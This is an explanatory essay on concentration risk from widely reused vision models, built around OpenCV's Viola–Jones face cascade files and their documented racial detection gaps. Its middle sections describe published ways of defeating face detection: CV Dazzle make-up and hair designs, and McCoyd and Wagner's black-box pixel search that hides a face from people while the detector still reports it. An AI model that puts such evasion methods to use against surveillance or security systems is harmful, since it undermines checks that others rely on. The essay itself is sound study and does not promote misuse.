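# Concentration risk from widely reused pretrained models in computer vision

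## Concentration risk and how to measure it

Concentration risk in computer vision is the risk that many image-recognition systems fail at the same time because they depend on the same component, usually a model that someone else trained and published. Developers reuse published models because most lack the data, computing power and time to train a good one, and any weakness in the model carries over to the systems they build with it.

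Joy Buolamwini encountered two social robots that failed to detect her face because they relied on the same software. In 2010, according to the MIT Media Lab's *The digital activist taking human prejudice out of our machines*, she was an undergraduate at Georgia Tech working with a robot that could detect her roommate's light-skinned face but not her own. Buolamwini recalls in a talk on algorithmic bias that the robot was supposed to play peek-a-boo, and that she used her roommate's face to finish the assignment. The next year she toured a start-up in Hong Kong, where a demonstration of the company's social robot worked on everyone until her turn. She asked the developers why and learned that they had used "the same generic facial recognition software" as she had.

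The failed part of that software was a detector, a model that locates objects, such as faces, in an image. The detector was pretrained, meaning that one party had learned its parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from example images and other people then reused them. Both robots were downstream systems of the same detector, meaning applications built on a pretrained model that someone else made.

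Newer vision systems often share an encoder rather than a finished detector. An encoder, also called a backbone, is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that the later parts use. A firm that wants to spot cracks in bridges can take a published encoder, add a small final part that sorts features into "crack" and "no crack", and train only that part. It can also fine-tune the model by training it further on pictures of bridges, which changes some or all of the original parameters. Two firms that fine-tune the same encoder end up with different systems, but the changes may not affect a weakness that both systems started with.

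Failures can be deliberate as well as accidental. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice. If many systems rely on one public model, an attacker can study that model at leisure, build adversarial examples against it, and try them on all of those systems.

### What the term covers

The term "concentration risk" comes from finance. The Basel Committee's *Studies on credit risk concentration* (2006), a working paper from the international body of bank supervisors, counts concentrated lending among the major causes of bank distress. One of its examples is the banks of Texas and Oklahoma in the 1980s, which lost heavily on energy and commercial property loans at the same time because local demand for property depended on oil. European Union law on the digital resilience of financial firms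 has a definition closer to software, describing "ICT concentration risk" as a dependence on critical technology providers such that a provider's failure could cause large losses, stop a firm's important functions or endanger financial stability. Applied to computer vision, the term means the risk of large simultaneous losses because many systems depend on the same component.

Concentration risk is easy to confuse with three related terms. One is a single point of failure, which is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system because it has no backup. This is a matter of one system's design, so a door lock with one face detector and no keypad has a single point of failure even if nobody else uses that detector. The same European regulation covers single points of failure in a separate article, which requires firms to identify them in their own technology.

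Concentration risk is the exposure to a common-mode failure, whether or not that failure ever happens. Electropedia's entry *common mode failure* (2014) defines it as the failure of two or more systems or components "in the same manner or mode due to a single event or cause". The definition of the closely related common cause failure from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, adds that a specific event triggers a systematic fault that was already present. In a shared vision model, the fault is the model's weakness and the trigger is some kind of image. For example, two robots that cannot see the same kinds of people fail together only if such people stand in front of both.

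*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, and argues that this can worsen decisions overall even when no shock occurs. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to systems that only share components, such as training data or a large pretrained model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than critics have supposed, and warns against judging it by a quick analogy with a field planted with one crop. Concentration risk is a narrower idea than monoculture. It concerns only how much can go wrong at once, and this amount can be calculated.

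Three cases test the definition.

The simplest form of concentration is many products using the same detector, though this can be hard to see from outside. Proctorio, a company that monitors online exams, says in *Setting the Record Straight* (2023) that it chose OpenCV, a free library of vision software, for face tracking ten years earlier. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reports that an outside researcher, Lucy Satheesan, traced the connection by reading the code of the company's browser extension and matching its file names to OpenCV's. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on financial firms, points out that a sector can acquire a shared dependency that no single firm can see or fix on its own. Proctorio also says that it includes OpenCV's default models alongside its own, which it trains on webcam images and compares with the defaults. The presence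 of a shared file is therefore weak evidence that a product depends on it, and the product adds to the concentration only to the extent that its results depend on that file.

Suppose one company's 50,000 cars run the same network, and it misreads a certain road sign in low sun. The losses could be large and simultaneous, so this is concentration risk. It also fits the description "identical components exposed to identical or nearly-identical conditions" in *Item C-13*, from the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It fits poorly with monoculture, because there is only one decision-maker and the company may have trained the network itself. The company also knows where every car is and can send each one a correction, whereas the publisher of a freely downloadable model usually has no list of its users.

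Two different networks trained on the same images share data but no model. If the images contain few faces of some kind, both networks may miss such faces. This counts as concentration risk to the extent that their failures coincide. Someone who counted models would find two and might call the arrangement diversified. A usable measure must therefore capture both how use is spread across models and how strongly the failures of different models are correlated.

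### The index and the variance formula

Economists measure the spread of use with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the share of all use that belongs to model i, and the shares add up to 1. If everyone uses one model, H is 1. If ten models have a tenth each, H is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Squaring gives the big shares most of the weight. With one model at 70% and three at 10%, H is 0.52. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, notes that the reciprocal, 1/H, works as an effective number of equal-sized participants. For these four models it is 1.9, so use is about as concentrated as it would be with two equal-sized models.

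The link from H to risk takes a few lines of algebra. Treat everything that runs on model i as one system with share wᵢ. On a given occasion let Xᵢ be 1 if that system fails and 0 if it works. Every system fails with the same probability p, and any two systems' failures have the same correlation r, where r = 0 means that the failures are unrelated and r = 1 that they always coincide. The share of use that fails at once is

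S = Σ wᵢXᵢ

Its average is p, whatever the shares are. Its variance, which measures how widely S swings around that average, has two parts. Each system contributes wᵢ² times its own variance, p(1 − p), and these terms add up to p(1 − p)H. Each pair of different systems contributes wᵢwⱼ times their covariance, r·p(1 − p). Because the shares sum to 1, the products wᵢwⱼ over all pairs (each taken in both orders) sum to 1 − H. Adding the two parts gives

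Var(S) = p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)] = p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)H]

Take p = 0.02, so that each system fails on one occasion in fifty. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Arrangement | H | r | Average share failing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | – | 2% | 0.14 |
| Ten equal models, independent | 0.1 | 0 | 2% | 0.044 |
| Ten equal models, correlated | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2% | 0.127 |

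The expected loss is 2% in every row, because concentration changes the spread of outcomes but not the average. With one model, nothing fails 98% of the time and everything fails 2% of the time. With ten independent models, nothing fails about 82% of the time, exactly one model fails about 17% of the time, and two or more fail together about 1.6% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is negligible.

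The bottom row is the most worrying because the risk is high even though the market looks healthy by the ordinary standard. Ten suppliers with equal shares give an H of 0.1, and United States merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated only above 0.18 (1,800 on the 10,000-point scale that regulators use). But with r = 0.8, the standard deviation is nearly as high as with a single model, and the variance is the same as with about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models would hardly help, because as H approaches zero the variance falls only to r·p(1 − p), here a standard deviation of 0.125.

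Bank lending gives a rough idea of how much the correlation term can matter. The Basel Committee paper separates name concentration (lending too much to a few borrowers, analogous to H) from sector concentration (lending to many borrowers exposed to the same conditions, analogous to r). For a typical commercial bank with a medium to large loan book, it estimates that name concentration adds 2 to 8% to a standard measure of potential loss, while sector concentration can raise the capital a bank needs by 20 to 40%.

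There is evidence of such a floor among AI models too, although not from computer vision. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) had language models make simulated trading decisions, removed the part of each model's behaviour that market fundamentals explained, and correlated what was left across 21 pairs of models. The correlation was stronger in more capable pairs. The study concludes that correlated errors leave a level of risk that diversification alone cannot remove. The value of r for vision models still has to come from tests on images.

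### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that all models fail equally often. When failure rates differ, splitting use among models can change the expected loss as well as the standard deviation. Suppose model A fails 1% of the time and model B, independently, 3%. If everyone uses A, the expected loss is 1% and the standard deviation is 0.0995. Splitting use evenly between the two is a bad trade because it doubles the expected loss to 2% and lowers the standard deviation only to 0.0987. The Basel paper describes the same problem with HHI in lending. The index works well when loans differ only in size, but it becomes unreliable when borrowers also differ in how likely they are to default and in how much the bank then loses.

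A more general form replaces H with a sum that takes in each model's own failure rate and each pair's own correlation. It comes from an unlikely place. In October 2026 Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, modelled farms that each take advice from one of several models. Part of every error is specific to the farm, and across many farms those parts cancel out. The rest is common to all farms that use the same model, and it does not cancel. The resulting systemic loss is proportional to

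qᵀΣq

where q is the list of adoption shares and Σ is a table of the covariances between the models' common errors. Belgaid calls this the covariance-weighted adoption portfolio. It shrinks back to a multiple of HHI only if the common errors are independent and the models equally risky. The paper's correlations are assumed settings and its subject is crops, so what carries over to vision is the algebra.

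For vision models, each diagonal entry of Σ would be pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and each other entry would be the correlation between two models' failures multiplied by both their standard deviations. With equal rates and equal correlations, this reduces to the formula above. Fine-tuning breaks the assumption that all systems built on one model fail together, and Belgaid's split between common and local error suggests a way to account for this. If many small systems make up the whole market and all use the same model, but their failures correlate at only s = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.099 instead of 0.14.

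Failures also differ in how much harm they do. A share of use gives the same weight to a phone that fails to sort a holiday photo and a car that fails to see a pedestrian. Weighting each system by the damage its failure could do partly corrects this. A harder problem is whether simultaneous failures are worse than the same number of failures spread over time. If harm simply adds up, the three rows of the table are equally bad and concentration adds no harm. It does add harm when, say, human inspectors can replace a tenth of the machines but not all of them. Belgaid assumes that systemic harm grows with the square of the total error. Under that assumption, one model at p = 0.02 does about 8.5 times the expected harm of ten independent ones. The square is a modelling choice, however, and anyone who invokes concentration risk has to explain why simultaneous losses are worse in the case at hand.

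Finally, the formula treats p as a matter of chance, although attackers choose which models to target. If finding a weakness in a model costs an attacker C once, and reaching every system in use would bring in G, then a model with share w is worth attacking whenever wG is greater than C. With invented figures of C = $50,000 and G = $1 million, any model with more than 5% of use is a target. Attacking a single universal model brings in $1 million, for a profit of $950,000. Ten equal models bring in $100,000 each, so all ten are still worth attacking, but the total profit falls to $500,000. With thirty equal models, no attack is profitable. Under these assumptions, popularity raises the chance of failure, so concentration increases the average loss as well as the spread. The calculation also assumes that each model's weakness has to be found separately. If an attack developed on one of the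 thirty models works on the others, the attacker pays C once and reaches every system.

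## How the Viola–Jones cascade finds faces and how one trained file spread

OpenCV's face detection files rest on a method that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001 in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. It was about as accurate as other detectors of the time but far faster. They reported that it took about 0.067 seconds to search a picture of 384 by 288 pixels on a 700 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary desktop processor. At 15 pictures a second, it was roughly 15 times faster than the detector most researchers had considered the fastest. The method also stores everything learned in training as a fairly short list of numbers, so a finished detector could be shared as a single text file.

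### Windows and rectangles

The detector examines a greyscale picture one square window at a time. The window starts at 24 by 24 pixels. The program slides it over the whole picture, makes it 1.25 times larger, and repeats, so that it can find faces of different sizes. It classifies each window as face or non-face. The standard test set of the time had 130 photographs containing 507 faces, and the finest scan that Viola and Jones ran on it covered 75,081,800 windows, or about 148,000 for every face. Nearly all the work consists of rejecting windows without faces, so each rejection has to take little computation.

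To classify a window, the detector computes numbers called Haar-like features. The simplest feature is the sum of the pixel values in one rectangle minus the sum in a neighbouring rectangle of the same size. Other features use three or four rectangles. Eyes are usually darker than the cheeks below them, so a rectangle over the eyes and another over the upper cheeks have clearly different sums on most faces.

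Adding up pixels one by one would be slow, because a rectangle can cover hundreds of them. Viola and Jones avoided this with the integral image, a table in which each entry holds the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of a position, including the position itself:

ii(x, y) = Σ i(x′, y′), over all x′ ≤ x and y′ ≤ y

Here i is the original picture and ii the integral image. The program fills the table in one pass. For a picture of four by four pixels it might look like this:

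| Row | Pixel values, columns 1–4 | Integral image, columns 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 3, 1 | 5, 7, 10, 11 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 8, 6 | 6, 12, 23, 30 |
| 3 | 2, 7, 9, 3 | 8, 21, 41, 51 |
| 4 | 4, 1, 2, 5 | 12, 26, 48, 63 |

Suppose the program needs the sum of the block in rows 2–3 and columns 3–4. It starts with the entry at the block's bottom right corner, 51, which is the sum of everything in the first three rows. It subtracts 11 (row 1, column 4) to remove the pixels above the block and 21 (row 3, column 2) to remove those to the left. This subtracts the two pixels at the top left twice, so the program adds back their sum, 7 (row 1, column 2). The result is 51 − 11 − 21 + 7 = 26, the same as 8 + 6 + 9 + 3. Four look-ups are enough for a rectangle of any size.

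The block just to the left, in columns 1–2, sums to 14, so a feature that subtracts it from the right block has the value 12. The two blocks share two corners, so this feature needs six look-ups instead of eight.

Because the computation takes the same time at every size, the program can enlarge the window instead of shrinking the picture. Most earlier detectors scanned a series of shrunken copies of the picture. Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, the journal version of the work, put the time for making twelve such copies at about 0.05 seconds, nearly as long as their whole search took.

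### How AdaBoost picks the features

A 24 by 24 window has 576 pixels but about 160,000 possible rectangle features by the 2004 paper's count, or more than 180,000 by the 2001 paper's. Most of these features don't help find faces, so Viola and Jones used AdaBoost, a general method for combining many weak tests into a strong one, to choose a few useful features and decide how much each should count.

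Training starts from a set of windows with labels, "face" or "not a face", and a weight for each example. Every feature f becomes a simple test with a threshold θ and a direction p, which is 1 or −1:

h = 1 ("face") if p·f < p·θ, and 0 otherwise

In each round, AdaBoost finds the best threshold for every feature and keeps the single test with the lowest weighted error, ε. It then multiplies the weights of the examples that this test classified correctly by β = ε/(1 − ε). Because β is below 1 whenever the test does better than chance, the examples it got wrong count for relatively more in the next round. The test's vote has weight α = log(1/β). After training, the combined classifier outputs "face" if the tests that vote for a face carry at least half of the total weight.

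The early tests in the 2001 detector had error rates of 0.1 to 0.3, and the later ones, which had to classify harder examples, had error rates of 0.4 to 0.5. With natural logarithms, a test with an error rate of 0.2 has a vote weight of 1.39 and one with an error rate of 0.45 has a weight of 0.20, so the better test counts about seven times as much.

The first feature AdaBoost selected compared the eyes with the upper cheeks, and the second compared the eyes with the bridge of the nose. AdaBoost selected these patterns, without anyone programming them in, because they best separated the faces in the training set from everything else. A different set of faces could have led to different features and thresholds.

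A single classifier with 200 features found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one window in 14,084. At 578,000 windows per photograph, that means about 41 false alarms in each one. The classifier took 0.7 seconds per picture, which was too slow for video. Adding features would have made it more accurate but even slower.

### The cascade and its arithmetic

Viola and Jones solved both problems by splitting the classifier into stages. A window that fails any stage is rejected immediately, and only a window that passes every stage counts as a face. The early stages use very few features, so rejecting most of the picture takes almost no computation.

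Let dᵢ be the share of faces that stage i passes and fᵢ the share of non-faces that it passes, counting only the windows that reach it. For a cascade of K stages, the overall detection rate D and false-positive rate F are

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K and F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

The formulas do not assume that the stages make unrelated errors, because each rate already applies only to the windows that the earlier stages let through. The 2004 paper gives the example of ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces:

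D = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and F = 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

A stage that accepts three non-faces in ten is too inaccurate to use alone, but ten in sequence reduce the false alarms to about 3.4 per photograph in a scan as fine as the one above. Each stage can also reject real faces, and these losses add up. If each stage passed 95% of faces, ten stages together would find only 60%. Trainers therefore lower each stage's voting threshold until almost every face passes, and accept the extra false alarms. With two features and a lowered threshold, an opening stage passed all the faces in a validation set and still rejected half of the non-faces.

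The same rates determine how much time the cascade saves. If each of ten stages has 20 features and passes 30% of the windows it receives, the average window needs 20 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …) features, or about 29 of the 200. Viola and Jones built a cascade of this shape that was about as accurate as a single 200-feature classifier and nearly ten times faster.

Rejection is final, so if a window containing a face fails the second stage, no later stage can restore it. The detector is also deterministic. A detection rate of 0.90 means that it finds 90% of the faces in a test set and misses the same 10% on every run, not that each face has a one-in-ten chance of being missed. A copy with the same numbers and scan settings on another machine will miss the same faces. In the variance formula, the correlation between two such copies is therefore 1 as long as they receive the same pictures.

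The full detector of 2001 had 38 stages and 6,061 features, with 1, 10, 25, 25 and 50 in the first five stages. It computed an average of 10 features per window on the test photographs. The 2004 paper gives a total of 6,060 features, with two in the first stage, and an average of 8 per window. Both papers used 4,916 training faces from a random crawl of the web, and the 2001 paper doubled that number by adding their mirror images. Each new stage trained on non-face windows that the earlier stages had accepted as faces.

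On the test set, this detector found 91.4% of faces with 50 false alarms in total, and 76.1% with 10. Viola and Jones also trained two more detectors in a similar way and took a majority vote of the three. Detection rose to 81.1% at 10 false alarms but only to 92.1% at 50, and it fell slightly at 167, from 93.9% to 93.7%. They attributed the modest gain to the correlation of the detectors' errors. This is an early example in computer vision of the floor that the variance formula predicts.

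### What the trained file contains

A cascade file stores the numbers learned in training. For each feature, it gives the position, size and weight of each rectangle. OpenCV's *Cascade Classifier for Object Detection* gives the example of a feature with three stripes. The program takes the sum of the pixel values over the whole area and subtracts three times the sum over the middle stripe, where the 3 makes up for the stripe's smaller area. The file also stores a threshold for each test and, as Intel's *Object Detection Using Haar-like Features* describes, two output values, one for each side of the threshold. Correcting for the contrast in the window reduces the effect of lighting. The program adds up the outputs of each stage's tests and rejects the window if the sum is below that stage's threshold.

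The file contains no pictures. Anyone can open it and read every threshold, but the numbers do not reveal whose faces produced them.

The best-known file is haarcascade_frontalface_default.xml. The University of Jena's catalogue entry, *Stump-based 24x24 discrete(?) adaboost frontal face detector*, lists Rainer Lienhart, then a researcher at Intel, as its creator. "Stump-based" means that each test uses a single feature, and 24x24 is the window size. The question mark is in the original, so the variant of AdaBoost is uncertain. Lefkovits (2009), in *Assessment of Building Classifiers for Face Detection*, counted 25 stages and 2,913 features in the file. With two or three rectangles per feature, the file contains very roughly 40,000 to 50,000 numbers.

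Little is known about the training data. Lefkovits credits OpenCV's frontal face files to Lienhart and two Intel colleagues, Alexander Kuranov and Vadim Pisarevsky, and reports that none of the people who released such classifiers published their training sets. Lienhart had proposed using 5,000 faces and 3,000 other images, but his proposal does not show what the default file was trained on.

The default file was probably not the best detector the group knew how to make. Lienhart, Kuranov and Pisarevsky (2003), in *Empirical Analysis of Detection Cascades of Boosted Classifiers for Rapid Object Detection*, found that small decision trees trained with Gentle AdaBoost did better than single-feature tests trained with discrete AdaBoost. If the Jena description is right, the default file uses single-feature tests and discrete AdaBoost.

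OpenCV also included alternatives. The copy of version 4.5.1 in Debian, a Linux distribution, has 17 cascade files, among them detectors for eyes, smiles, whole bodies, cat faces and Russian number plates. Four are for human faces seen from the front. Lefkovits tested all four on 105 photographs with 368 faces, along with several classifiers of her own training, the best of which appears in the last row:

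| Detector | Stages | Features | Faces found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frontalface_default | 25 | 2,913 | 344 | 192 |
| frontalface_alt | 22 | 2,135 | 337 | 106 |
| frontalface_alt2 | 20 | 1,047 | 344 | 143 |
| frontalface_alt_tree | 47 | 8,468 | 325 | 61 |
| Lefkovits, Class_05 | 12 | 1,632 | 329 | 1,190 |

The default and alt2 found the same number of faces, missing 24 each, but the default raised more false alarms. If the misses were unrelated, we would expect the two files to have missed only one or two of the same faces. The published totals do not show how many faces both files missed, so they cannot show how much protection a developer gained by switching from one file to the other.

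### Why so few people trained their own

Anyone could retrain the detector in principle, since OpenCV included the training program. According to Debian's *Rapid Object Detection With A Cascade of Boosted Classifiers*, a copy of OpenCV's own guide, the user had to collect pictures without faces and list them in a text file, mark the coordinates of every face in another set of pictures, convert the faces to a common size, choose target rates for the stages, and keep a separate marked set for testing. The guide recommends about 7,000 positive and 3,000 negative samples per stage. Its worked example is a company logo because a program can generate thousands of samples from one picture of a logo, which does not work for faces.

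Computing time was the other obstacle. Viola and Jones needed weeks to train the original 38 stages on one machine, though they later cut this to about a day by spreading the work over several processors. Lefkovits used 3,000 faces, 27,000 other images and a small 18 by 18 window, and needed about 30 seconds to select each feature, or more than eight hours for a thousand. She estimated that training with the two million background pictures needed for a very low false-alarm rate would take at least a month on the same computer.

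Despite the effort, her Class_05 found 15 fewer faces than the default and raised six times as many false alarms, as the table shows. Lefkovits blamed the lower detection rate on her training pictures, which mostly showed young Europeans without beards, few of them wearing glasses. She also mentioned several failed attempts by others and concluded that OpenCV's classifiers were the best available for frontal faces. Most developers could load a good detector with one line of code, while training their own would have taken weeks and probably produced a worse one.

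Some people trained their own cascades. OpenMV's *Viola Jones Face Detector* describes a version for the CMUcam3, a small programmable camera, trained on a Carnegie Mellon face database. It uses the same algorithm as OpenCV's detector but different trained values, so a flaw in Lienhart's file would not necessarily appear in it.

### How the files spread

Intel released the first public version of OpenCV in 2000, and by 2003 the library included the cascade trainer and a trained face detector. *FaceDetection*, a tutorial for OpenCV 1 on the project's wiki, says that users often asked in the library's discussion group how to run the face detection sample. It provides complete programs to paste in that load haarcascade_frontalface_alt.xml. One set of instructions has the reader copy the file from OpenCV's folder into their own project's folder, where it stays the same when the library changes.

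Later tutorials also loaded a pretrained cascade file, but not always the same one. OpenCV's Python tutorial loads the default file, while its general cascade tutorial loads alt. OpenCV's JavaScript edition, which brought the files to web pages, has a version of the tutorial too. The default file also appears in commercial textbooks. A table in O'Reilly's *Implementing face detection using OpenCV cascade classifiers* lists frontalface_default as the default face detector. Packt's *Getting Haar cascade data*, from a book on OpenCV 5, still teaches with it, although version 5 moved the cascade code out of the library's main modules.

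Other software projects also include the files. OpenIMAJ, a Java library, includes OpenCV's cascades and uses frontalface_default unless the programmer picks another. Bokeh, a Python library for drawing charts, includes that file in its sample data. A package for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, includes the cascades, among them the full-body detector by Kruppa and Schiele (2004) of ETH Zurich.

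*FaceHaarCascade Class*, a reference page for the .NET library Accord, describes the library's default face detector as a "hard-coded partial transcription" of OpenCV's alt file, based on someone else's code. A developer who used this class might never have seen the name OpenCV. File-name matching, which exposed Proctorio's link to OpenCV, would miss numbers written into source code under another name.

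### How many systems used them

Nobody appears to have counted the systems that ran OpenCV's face cascades, and the available figures measure other things. The publisher's page for the 2003 Intel paper showed 356 citations in 2024, which indicates interest among researchers but doesn't measure how many products used the cascades.

Download counts for OpenCV are a poor measure of how widely the cascade is used because the library does so much else. The 17 cascade files take up about 10 of the 268 megabytes in the Debian package, and someone who installs OpenCV to resize photographs gets them too. Automated systems that reinstall the library for every test inflate the count further. The count also misses copies of the cascade downloaded with OpenIMAJ or Accord.

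Finding the code inside a large product is not much better evidence of use. The source code of Android 9 includes OpenCV's cascade software, with a licence notice from Intel (2000), but this does not show that any phone used it to find faces. Zhang (2010), in a survey of face detection, credits Viola and Jones with making it practical in digital cameras and photo software. This is evidence that the algorithm succeeded, but a camera maker could train it on its own pictures without using OpenCV's files, so the survey does not provide the shares of use needed to calculate the HHI.

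## The failures that users of the cascade shared

Everyone who downloads OpenCV's default face detection file gets the same one, including people who want to defeat it. Some of them learned to hide real faces from the detector, and others to make it report faces where people saw none. Many more people encountered its failures by accident, when a camera did not detect their faces.

### Hiding a face with make-up and hair

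In 2010 Adam Harvey, then a master's student at New York University, designed hairstyles and make-up that hid a face from OpenCV's cascades but not from people. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that the designs reverse the light and dark areas that the cascade tests. Harvey first searched for the detector's ideal face with a genetic algorithm, which varies pictures at random and keeps the best-scoring ones. The resulting pictures had dark areas around the eyes, a clear nose bridge, darkness under the nose and strong symmetry.

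The designs target those features. Harvey recommends light colours on dark skin and dark colours on light skin, with hair or make-up over part of the nose bridge and one or both eyes. Dark hair across the nose bridge, for example, weakens the contrast between the eyes and the nose, which was the second feature AdaBoost chose for the original detector. The cascade rejects a window as soon as one stage fails, so a design has to make nearly every window around the face fail at least one of the 20 to 25 stages.

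Harvey tested five looks against four OpenCV files. All five prevented detection with the default, alt and alt2 files for frontal faces, and four also prevented it with the file for faces in profile. A developer who replaced the default file with alt or alt2 would have gained no protection against these looks. The sample is small, and Harvey designed the looks to prevent detection, so the result does not show how often the files miss the same ordinary faces. The photographs also had the pose and lighting of a passport picture, and Harvey warns that overhead or more direct light moves the shadows and can change the outcome.

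These CV Dazzle designs targeted face detection, the step before recognition, although CV Dazzle has a reputation for defeating recognition itself. If the detector finds no face, the recognition program has nothing to identify. Harvey says that other kinds of detector require different designs, and since 2016 he has advised against using the first five looks. Two looks from 2020 are meant for deep networks and disturb the geometric relationships between parts of the face, but Harvey's table of results does not cover them.

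Harvey also calls the cascade a "single point of failure" for the security industry, arguing that it was the only face detection algorithm until about 2013 to 2016. This claim is too strong, because other detectors existed before Viola and Jones published theirs. Companies could also train their own cascades, and Harvey tested only OpenCV's files.

### Making the detector see a face

In *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, McCoyd and Wagner (2016) tried to make the detector report a face that people would not notice. They imagined someone carrying a notebook with a patterned cover past a guard. The guard would see nothing odd, but the security system would count an extra person. They attacked haarcascade_frontalface_default.xml in OpenCV 3.1.1, with nearly all settings at their defaults.

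The attack did not use the thresholds in the cascade file. Its program gave the detector a picture and got back only a yes or no. The usual methods for fooling a classifier need a score that changes gradually, so they could not be used. The attack started with a greyscale portrait and tried to turn it into a harmless cover picture, such as a slab of granite, while the detector kept answering yes.

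Their first attempt was a simple blend. Each pixel of the new picture was

s = r·c + (1 − r)·f

where c is the pixel's value in the cover, f its value in the face, and r the share of cover. It failed with all three covers they tried:

| Cover | Highest r at which the detector found the face | Lowest r at which the researchers no longer saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 16% | 58% |
| Sand | 8% | 74% |
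| Grey | 45% | 95% |

The detector stopped finding a face well before the blend was strong enough to fool people. Next they replaced a random selection of pixels with pixels from the cover, making 300 pictures for each setting. That failed too, as did a mixture of the two methods. But with a few of the random selections, the detector kept finding a face after far more pixels had been replaced, which suggested using its output to guide the choice of pixels.

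The guided search picks a pixel at random, moves its brightness halfway towards the cover's, and runs the detector. If the detector still finds a face in about the same place, the program keeps the change; otherwise it reverses the change. The search stops when no more changes succeed. The detector therefore finds a face in every picture the search produces, but with granite, sand and white covers the researchers no longer noticed one.

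These pictures stopped working when the researchers showed them on a tablet and filmed them with a webcam. This is likely because the search ends with pictures that the detector barely accepts, so a little blur or noise is enough to make it reject them.

McCoyd and Wagner then measured how their tablet and camera changed a picture and simulated five of the effects: enlarged pixels, a brighter centre, altered contrast, blur and random noise. The new search ran each candidate change through the simulation ten times and kept it only if the detector found the face every time. Weaker rules, such as two out of three, let too many bad changes through by luck. A change that leaves the face detectable only 10% of the time will pass a two-out-of-three test about once in 36 tries, which is often in a search of many thousands of steps. It will pass a ten-out-of-ten test only once in ten billion tries.

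With a white cover, one run of this search produced pictures that looked like abstract dot art. The researchers measured how often the detector found a face in four of them:

| Steps completed | Found in simulation | Found through tablet and camera |
|---|---|---|
| 16,144 | 100% | 18% |
| 17,005 | 100% | 9% |
| 22,614 | 87% | 97% |
| 26,681 | 96% | 70% |

The 97% is the rate for the best of these four pictures, so it does not mean that 97% of attempts succeed. The simulation also predicted the real camera's results poorly, as the first two rows show. The attack failed with granite because the search needed about 9,000 steps to hide the face from people, and by 6,000 steps the detector had stopped finding it through the camera.

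The test conditions favoured the attack. The tablet and webcam sat in fixed positions inside a low-glare box, and only the researchers judged whether a face was visible. Their abstract mentions printed pictures, but the experiments they describe used the tablet. They did not study face recognition or attack any product on sale. A picture would also have to match an authorised person to open a door that checks identity, and McCoyd and Wagner left that problem to later work.

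The experiment shows why a public file is convenient for an attacker. Finding the best picture took roughly 226,000 runs of the detector, at ten tests a step. Trying that many pictures in front of someone else's security camera would be slow and conspicuous, but a search on the attacker's own copy took a few hours. The attacker can then try the picture on every system that uses the file. The experiment did not test how well one picture would work across products with different cameras and settings.

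### Faces missed by accident

Joy Buolamwini's experience with two robots that failed to detect her face is the best-known example of an unplanned shared failure. From the one in Hong Kong, she learned that algorithmic bias can travel "as quickly as it takes to download some files". She had the same trouble later at MIT with a device she built to lay digital masks over her reflection. In her talk, she says it was "really hard to test it unless I wore a white mask". She does not name the software. OpenCV's cascade would fit the dates, but nothing in her account confirms that it was used.

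There are measurements for OpenCV's models themselves. Lucy Satheesan, who traced Proctorio's detector to OpenCV, also tested the models on images with nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a collection labelled by race. According to Motherboard, they failed to detect faces at these rates:

| Label | Images with a missed face |
|---|---|
| Black | 57% |
| Middle Eastern | 41% |
| White | 40% |
| East Asian | 37% |
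| Southeast Asian or Indian | 35% |
| Latinx | 33% |

The gap of 17 percentage points between Black and white faces is far too large to be chance in a sample this size. But the models missed white faces more often than those of three other groups, so the table does not show that they did steadily worse as skin got darker.

The models also did badly on every group, whereas the default file missed fewer than 7% of faces in Lefkovits's test. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference. Proctorio objects that FairFace includes partial side views, children, cartoons and people hiding their faces, and that none of its pictures came from a webcam. This is a fair objection to using the overall rates to predict failures in exams, but it explains the racial gap only if the difficult pictures are more common among Black faces, which Proctorio does not argue. Motherboard also describes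 a picture in which the models found a white face but missed a Black face in nearly the same position.

Pose and lighting are known to affect detection, though the evidence is less exact. Viola and Jones noted in their 2004 paper that their detector became unreliable when a face turned more than about 45 degrees towards profile or tilted more than about 15 degrees sideways, and that strong light from behind sometimes made it fail. These were informal observations of their detector, not measurements of Intel's file. In a *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Proctorio accepts that face detection depends on lighting and can fail because of glare on glasses, but says this applies to everyone regardless of skin colour.

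Poor lighting can make face detection less accurate for everyone, but more so for some people. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) measured how much worse commercial detectors performed on degraded images, and reported average errors of 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for those with lighter skin. Dim lighting raised the errors for both groups. The study tested companies' own services rather than OpenCV's cascade file, so replacing the cascade does not by itself remove the disparity.

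A miss rate for single photographs can also understate the trouble a person has with a live camera, because the person's face, glasses and lighting hardly change from frame to frame, so the detector's answer hardly changes either. If each frame had an independent 57% chance of a miss, the detector would miss a face in ten frames running only about 0.4% of the time. Some Black students told Motherboard that Proctorio failed to recognise them at every test. The Verge's *Students of color are getting flagged to their teachers* (2021) explains that when the software does not find a face, it flags the student to the instructor.

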